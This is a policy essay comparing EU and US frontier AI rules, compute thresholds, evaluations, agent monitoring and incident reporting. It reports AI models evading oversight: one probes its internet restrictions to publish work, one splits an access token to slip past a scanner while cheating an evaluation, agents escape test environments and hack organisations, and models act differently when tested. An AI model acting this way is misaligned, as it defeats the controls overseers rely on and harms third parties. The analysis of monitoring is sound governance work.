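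The code regulates a company's internal organisation in more detail than the state laws do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's Commitment 8, which requires a provider to say in its framework who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the owners, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. An engineer with a worrying test result should then be able to look up in the framework whom to tell.

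The EU also comes closer to regulating results. A provider must mitigate systemic risk as well as describe its approach, and the AI Office can judge for itself whether the provider has done enough. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require changes that reduce risk. The office could therefore challenge the developer in the earlier example that waited for success rates to triple, whereas California's Attorney General could act only if the company had broken its own rule or misled people about it.

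The possible fines differ even more. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that must have a framework. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum would be €600 million, or 3%. Fines for repeated violations could add up in the American states, and bad publicity may worry a developer more than a fine. Even so, $1 million is small compared with what a company could lose by delaying a major release.

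The AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes the Commission questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, which include sorting emergency patients, would matter more to a hospital. But legislators have postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

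### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it calls on companies to establish:

| Layer | What it is supposed to do |
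|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls and monitoring work and that staff fix the problems they find |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all the others and ensure that the company fixes the problems |

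This is a sensible design for a company. It divides responsibilities much as the EU code does, but adds an outside auditor, and it addresses the weak risk governance in most developers' published frameworks. The accord would also give the board information from sources other than the managers who want to release a model.

However, the information goes no further than the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so it gives no official the power to demand an auditor's report or penalise a company that never appoints an auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord allows that legislation may eventually make sense, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,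 called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The state laws could make some of these promises enforceable. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe its internal governance, and the developer must comply with the framework. A signatory that wrote the four layers into its California framework and then left the board committee empty could face a penalty. Signatories could avoid that risk by leaving the layers out of the framework or describing them loosely.

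A federal process for vetting models before release is harder for outsiders to assess. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share the details only with a select group of companies. Secrecy may protect sensitive tests, such as those for weapons. But a hospital choosing between two models could not tell which tests either had passed, and researchers could not point out dangers the tests had missed.

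### Who should choose the thresholds?

Critics of this approach object that developers set their own targets. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that even the AI Office, with its stronger powers, has to enforce definitions that providers partly control. A provider decides what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. These decisions affect how safe the model is, but the provider does not have to disclose them as decisions.

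Competition makes the objection stronger. A developer with a strict threshold may have to delay a model while a rival with a looser one releases its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether it had met the conditions for doing so, which included a public acknowledgement and a check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

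The main defence is that regulators do not yet know enough to choose better targets. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Under their approach, the state trusts developers, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the developers' claims and use what they learn to make better policy. Several contributors to the report have since taken jobs at the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports.

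This is a convincing reason not to write a number into a statute today. If a legislature had set the limit at a doubling of novices' success in 2025, it would have had little evidence for choosing that over a tripling, and developers would have had to keep testing for it even after better measures appeared. Too strict a limit could also delay useful models without making anyone safer.

But the defence depends on verification, where SB 53 is weakest. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but the law does not give it the power to test a model or inspect the full results behind a summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity. A regulator that sees only what developers choose to summarise may know little more in five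 years about where to set the threshold than it does now.

Martino Lena proposes a shared public taxonomy for classifying these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. Each of the two developers in the example would have to disclose that it had measured a rise from 10% to 25% and what size of rise it considered meaningful. A regulator could then see that they had drawn opposite conclusions from the same result and ask the more permissive one to explain its conclusion. New York's new office might be able to require something similar, since it can consider additional reporting requirements. But disclosure alone would not stop the release, and a developer under commercial pressure might accept the embarrassment.

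The laws also differ in how they would use this knowledge to improve the rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. New York's office and the Illinois emergency management agency must report on incidents every year and can recommend changes to any part of their laws. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029, and the legislatures would still have to act on any recommendations. For now, of these authorities, only the AI Office has explicit powers to test a frontier model itself and demand that its developer reduce the risk.

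## Measuring AI systems in testing and in use

Regulators and boards rarely see an AI system at work. Most of what they know about it comes from four kinds of measurement, which other people take and then summarize.

| Measurement | Who can take it | What it shows | What a summary tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with rough checks by whoever supplies the chips | The scale of the training | How efficient the training was and what the model can do |
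| Evaluations | The developer and outsiders with access to the model | What the model did in a test | The test conditions and how hard the testers tried |
| Monitoring | Whoever holds the agents' logs | What agents did in real work | The runs nobody monitored and the violations the monitor missed |
| Usage statistics | Companies that run AI platforms, and outsiders with public data | Which uses are growing | What people did with the tools they obtained |

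### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion word fragments takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but slightly below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and the other state laws. SB 53 also counts later stages of training, so another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, would put the model over California's threshold.

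Compute is a convenient measure for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. A high compute threshold also spares most of the industry from regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

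But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed this on X, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Counting operations broadly, as California does, therefore doesn't change the result.

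SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. A company of its size must write a safety framework if even one of its models exceeds the compute threshold, and a reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. The gap is in the duties that apply to individual models. Anthropic does not have to publish a summary of its risk assessments for a new model below the threshold, even if the model is among the best in the world, though it publishes such reports anyway. A newer company that matched Anthropic's models without ever crossing the threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

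The EU's lower threshold covers more of these models, but it is unclear how many more because, according to McCandlish, many used far less than 10^26 operations.

Both thresholds will cover less each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, and in about seven months at the fastest.

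Developers can also get strong models without a large training run of their own. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way to do this. A finished model can also do better if it uses more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none of them attaches any duty to this extra computation.

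### What could replace the compute line

The simplest change would be to keep lowering the compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limits. But each reduction would bring more companies with unremarkable models under the rules, and the approach would fail completely if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

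Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. It reflects better methods as well as more compute. As Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) recounts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from Pachocki's published figures that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, a change that an official who followed only training compute might have missed.

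Loss can miss large differences in capability, though. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would encourage developers to rely on more. OpenAI also measured loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or compare the result with another company's.

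A legislature could instead set the threshold on a capability score, which is closer to what it cares about. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing scale has equal steps, so a ten-point gain may mean a large improvement at one point on the scale and a small one at another. This seriously weakens claims about speed, such as the finding in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index has lately risen almost twice as fast as before. It matters less for a legal threshold, which only has to put models in roughly the right order. The bigger drawback is that nobody can know the score until the developer has trained the model.

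It therefore makes sense to keep compute as a rough way of finding the companies, and to apply the duties to all their models that are about as capable as one above the compute threshold. The European Commission can already do something similar under the AI Act, by designating a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. California could consider the change in its yearly review of the law's definitions. The change would still miss a company whose models had all stayed below the threshold, so California would also need a designation power like the Commission's.

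### What a test result leaves out

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. Safety evaluations test how it tends to behave, such as whether it obeys a limit that stands in its way. Developers run most of these evaluations, but outsiders can run them if a developer gives them access.

Test conditions can affect a result as much as the model does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one set of hacking tests with the developers' filters switched off and gave agents access to the open internet, to find out what a capable attacker could achieve. AISI points out that the public does not get the models in this form, so a minister who hears only that "the model broke into the network" may overestimate the immediate danger. A pass is just as easy to misread, because it may mean only that the testers gave up early.

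How much a clean result shows also depends on the number of tests. Suppose a model breaks no rules in 300 independent runs. A model that broke them 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of such a result (0.99^300), so the testers can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 1%. If a company ran the model a million times a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 violations a day. To rule out a rate above ten in a million with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300,000 clean runs. A board paper that reads "no violations in testing" omits the number of runs, the violation rate they can rule out, and how often the model will run in use.

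Even 300,000 runs would not help if the tests differed from real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. In limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for internal messages, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions that kept it off the internet, found one and published its work. Earlier models had given up at this point, so a test designed around them would not have run long enough to reveal this behavior. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures.

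Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls "eval-awareness". METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, has found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

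### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. The usual wording today is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

In one example, OpenAI asked the same model to solve a problem, and the model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to recover them from the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

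Two measures failed here. The score was meant to measure skill at solving problems, but the model could have raised it by copying. The scanner checked for complete tokens to stop agents from using these passwords, but the model used one and still passed the check. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner, so anyone who read the log would have known, but a manager who received only the score would have seen a good result.

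The consequences can reach other companies. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to work out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

Companies respond to targets as well. If a regulator judged developers by their number of alarms, they could improve most easily by making their monitors less sensitive. A legal threshold for compute is also a target, so a developer that has reached 9 × 10^25 operations now has a reason to stop there. Anthropic's figures are no evidence that it was avoiding the law, since it had good commercial reasons to train its models cheaply.

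### Monitoring agents at work

Since tests miss some failures, developers also monitor agents in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that watches agents inside the company. It has four automated layers:

- probes that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity
- an AI model that reviews what the agent did
- an agent that investigates
- a further automated investigation.

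People then decide how to respond. This sequence lets checks that need few resources cover many runs, and saves the more demanding checks for suspicious cases. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic for anything the monitors missed. OpenAI also discusses how to monitor agents without teaching them to hide their behaviour. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because an agent that learns to avoid alarms may only get better at concealment.

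OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a different service for outside customers, in which the company reviews some of their agents for signs that they are misinterpreting instructions when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. The review happens after the event, so a hospital's agent might already have changed a patient's record when the alert arrives, and stopping the agent would not restore the record. The alert gives at most a category of concern, with no transcript. The system does not cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older interfaces. A hospital that uses that interface gets no alerts, and its managers could easily take the lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

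### Nine real alarms in a thousand

Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million runs a day and go out of bounds in ten of them. The developer's monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs.

| | Runs per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds | 10 | 9 |
| Within bounds | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,009 |

The monitor correctly classifies 99.9% of ordinary runs, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are real because ordinary runs far outnumber the runs it is meant to flag. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take 84 hours a day, which is the work of about eleven full-time reviewers.

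Managers can learn almost nothing from the number of alarms. If violations doubled to 20 a day, alarms would rise only from 1,009 to 1,018. But if an update to the monitor raised the share of ordinary runs it flags from 0.1% to 0.12%, alarms would rise by 200 with no change in the agents' behaviour.

A count of confirmed violations is much better, provided the reviewers check every alarm. If they have time for only 100 randomly chosen alarms, they will find no real violation on about two days in five. They could then truthfully report "no confirmed violations" on a day with ten real violations.

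A second monitor can make the work manageable. Suppose it examines the 1,009 alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. The reviewers then receive about 8 real alarms and 20 false ones, which one person can check in a morning. But the system now catches 81% of violations instead of 90%. A developer that reported only the first monitor's 90% would overstate the share of violations its system catches.

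GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks later filters pass on to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees have independently flagged, which proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of runs they monitor, the share of simulated attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection.

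The reviewers in the example could report each confirmed violation to managers as a separate case, describing what the agent did and what it could have damaged. They could report the daily count with the 81% detection rate, so that managers could work out that 8 confirmed violations probably mean about 10 in total, including two that nobody detected. Monthly totals would be better, since a change from 8 one day to 12 the next may be chance. The accuracy of the estimated total depends on how closely the simulated attacks resemble real violations, which nobody knows for a new kind of misbehaviour.

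The ratio of false to real alarms depends on how common misbehaviour is in the logs, so a developer cannot assume that a published ratio will hold for its own agents. Published ratios can be far lower than the one in the example. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

### Counting agents' tools from outside

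Evaluations and monitoring both depend on access that a developer or deployer controls. Stein (2026) measured agents without that access in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. Agents act through tools, which are small programs that let them do things like send an email or make a payment. Many developers publish these tools in a common format called the Model Context Protocol. Stein collected 177,436 of them, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it or change something. Stein used download counts, available for about 42,000 of the tools, as a rough measure of use.

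Tools for taking action rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, though AISI's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24%. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. The number of tool packages that could make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. The institute tracked these packages in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Public tools can also give early warning of what AI companies will offer. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered their own.

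This data is valuable to a regulator because it covers many companies at once and no company can edit it. But it records downloads, and Stein could not observe whether agents ever called the tools. It also excludes private tools, such as a connection a hospital builds between an agent and its patient records.

Although action tools made up a growing share of downloads, downloads of tools for reading and analysis must have grown too, because total downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million by AISI's count. Stein also rated the stakes of each tool's use by the occupation it supports, and rated most action tools medium. Computer systems administration is one of these medium-stakes occupations, yet Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patients' records. A regulator could use the study to decide which sectors to question, but would then need the deployers'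 own logs to find out what the agents had done.

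## When an incident must be reported, and to whom

When a developer's monitor detects an agent breaking into another organisation's computers, the victim may not know. In the United States, the developer often does not have to tell anyone. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law that generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour before it has caused concrete harm. State laws and the EU's AI Act require reports of some incidents. Voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 covers many more.

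### Trigger, clock, recipient and content

A reporting duty has four parts: a trigger, which determines whose incidents count and how serious they must be; a deadline; a recipient; and the required content of the report.

The trigger in California's SB 53 is a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. The statute recognises four kinds:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them
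- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind can occur before anyone is harmed, and even then the developer has to judge whether the deception was serious enough.

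When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. SB 53, in the text that CounselStack publishes, gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's law. But according to the governor's memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred.

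Suppose a developer finds suspicious logs on 1 March and concludes on 20 March that they show a critical safety incident. Under the memo's wording, the New York deadline runs from that conclusion, so the report is due on 23 March, and a slower investigation would push the date back. If California counts 1 March as the day of discovery, the report there is due on 16 March.

Who should receive an incident report depends on what needs to be done next. Under California's SB 53, most reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours.

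The required content is brief. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a New York report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. California requires the same four items. They are enough for an official to count incidents and choose which to follow up, but not to learn why a safeguard failed.

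| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police for 24-hour reports |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
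| Illinois, SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US federal key practices, voluntary | Control incident or near miss | No binding deadline | Affected parties, government and the public |

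The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines that start when a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. The deadline is shorter for a power cut than for a death, perhaps because a power cut can still spread. The first report can be incomplete. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

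Hacking alone less clearly counts as a serious incident under the Act. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that this guidance is not binding. They doubt that the Act's definition covers the July breach of Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

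Older American laws cover some other cases. Merken and Scarcella explain that a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and federal laws add duties in sectors such as health care. If the hospital's agent reads one patient's record to another caller, the hospital may have to tell the patient. These laws do not apply if the agent gives a caller with stroke symptoms an appointment for the following week, because no private information has leaked.

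### The federal key practices

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. NIST, NSA and CISA then issued guidance that Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes as the US government's most detailed on securing such tests. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. Its ten practices cover incidents from preparation to reporting.

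| Stage | Practices | What this involves |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Giving agents only the access they need, running drills, and opening a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and securing the monitors | Not relying only on other AI systems to watch the agents |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting the damage and shutting agents down | Keeping logs that are hard to tamper with |
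| Recover | 7. Strengthening containment before restarting | Having executives decide on a restart after they have heard the risks |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Sharing near misses as well as incidents with the three agencies |

Following the advice on monitoring would change common practice. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read.

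The agencies take care to separate a control incident from a cybersecurity incident. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as these examples from the hospital show:

- An outsider hides instructions in an email, and the agent obeys them and sends out a list of patients. This is a cybersecurity incident only, because the agencies count a hostile outsider's commands as instructions.
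- The agent phones a patient's employer to rearrange an appointment, although the hospital has told it to contact only patients. If the call is significant enough, this is a control incident only.
- The agent guesses a password to reach a locked calendar. This is both.

The distinction helps investigators because each case needs a different fix. The hospital could deal with the email by filtering what the agent reads, but a filter would not stop an agent that guesses passwords without being told to.

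The word "significant" is the weak point in the definition. The agencies want each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they leave further work on scoring for later. Two developers could therefore classify the same escape differently, much as they can set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In its press release, NSA (2026) adds to the confusion by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". Under the guidance, an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A developer that read only the press release might not report an agent that broke out of its test environment but stayed within the company's network.

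The voluntary key practices could still become legally binding. New York's office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that a developer that chooses such a standard must send the office copies of its reports, and breaks New York law if it fails to meet the standard. If the office approved the key practices, they would therefore bind any developer that chose them. The office would have good reason to want a reporting deadline added before approving them.

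The White House may also go further. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

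### Three delays

The time between an incident and its publication has three parts: from the event to its detection, from detection to the report, and from the report to public notice. The deadlines in the table limit only the time from detection to the report. Four incidents from 2026 show how long the other two parts can take.

In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September, told the police in early October and disclosed it publicly the same month. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before detection, which took about two months. A duty to report within an hour of detection would have shortened the delay by about two weeks at most. Anthropic would have needed better monitoring to find the tip in July.

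Slow detection also gives a fault time to recur. Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the episode to the government before making it public in October, about five months after the May applications. Anthropic could have prevented the August applications if it had detected the May ones at once and corrected the fault.

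OpenAI's main delay in Australia came after it detected the incident. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then told the government by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Companies have reason to wait, because early accounts are often wrong. The EU code deals with this by accepting an incomplete first report and requiring updates.

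In the fourth incident, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for a comment. A lab that runs a test may hold the logs and notice an intrusion before the developer does. The state laws place their reporting duties on the developer, so the lab could stay silent without breaking them, and the time limit for reporting would not start until the developer found out.

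Even a prompt report to a regulator may not reach the public for a long time. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, as the bill text from the law firm Sidley states. The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident reviewed on 2 January 2027 might not appear until 2028, and then only in anonymised form. Some secrecy is sensible while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but other developers could fix the same weakness sooner if they knew about it.

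### What each rule would have caught

The three state laws would probably not have required a report of any of the four incidents, even if all had been in force. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and an agent that submits the wrong form has not obviously deceived its developer. The OpenAI model that disguised an access token to get past a scanner comes closer to meeting the definition, but OpenAI would also have had to decide that the trick showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

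SB 53 also requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only encourages them for models below that threshold. According to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than that. If one of those models had sent the false tip, Anthropic would not have had to report it to California, even if someone had died as a result.

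The EU rules might have applied to the two intrusions. OpenAI signed the code, so if the Medicare breach was a serious cybersecurity breach, the company had five days to report it to the AI Office. The same deadline would apply to Google for Gemini's intrusions. The false tip and the visa applications are unlikely to qualify as reportable incidents, since the models used public forms and did no serious harm.

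The federal definition fits all four incidents. In each, an agent appears to have acted outside its task without instructions from anyone, a point Hoefer makes about the visa applications. The federal guidance has the broadest reporting trigger, but it is the weakest of the rules because a company could still ignore it. The agencies also published it after the incidents.

### The case for lower thresholds and wider coverage

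A high reporting threshold leaves a regulator with very little to learn from. California's first yearly report could be almost empty even after a summer of breakouts, and legislators might take that as evidence that the technology is under control. Hoefer notes that collecting near misses would show which safeguards fail repeatedly and which kinds of alarming behaviour seldom lead to harm.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes tying reporting to a developer's own safety claims. Developers would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, and would have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in it. For example, if a developer had claimed that agents under test could not reach live government websites, it would have had to report the first visa application, whether or not any harm was shown. A developer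 could reduce its reporting by claiming less, so a government agency would have to reject cases that were too vague.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act also covers too few organisations and models. They want reporting requirements to depend on how independently a system acts, where it operates and which tools it has, rather than on training compute. A small model with access to a hospital's prescriptions can do more damage than a large one that only drafts letters.

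They are also concerned about open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open model usually cannot see what people do with it. If the hospital ran its agent on such a model and the agent harmed a patient, the developer might never discover the incident, and the hospital would have no duty to report it under the state laws. New York's rules partly acknowledge this problem by letting a developer state the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated party has modified its model, but such a statement doesn't supply the missing information.

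Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover every organisation in the chain that deploys a model. This is right in principle, because deployers see harms that developers cannot. But legally requiring every deployer to report would be expensive, and small organisations would struggle to tell an AI fault from an ordinary software error.

### How many reports can an office read?

The main argument against a broad trigger is that officials would miss serious reports among trivial ones. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* compares this to the problem facing a company's cybersecurity team, which misses attacks if it defines an incident too narrowly and creates unnecessary work if it defines one too broadly. With a complicated definition, staff also lose time deciding whether an event qualifies.

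The size of the problem depends on who has to report. Johnson writes that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If developers had reported 1,000 of them in three months, and an official needed four hours to assess each one, the work would have taken 4,000 hours, or about eight officials working full time. A state might find this costly, but the federal government could easily afford it.

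Reports of near misses and reports from deployers would add far more. If ten developers each reported eight confirmed violations a day, the office would receive 7,280 reports in the same three months and need 56 officials. If 5,000 deployers each sent one report a week, it would receive 65,000 reports and need 500 officials. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the risk of overwhelming the office is a weak reason to exclude developers' control incidents, though a strong reason not to require a full report of every deployer's mistake.

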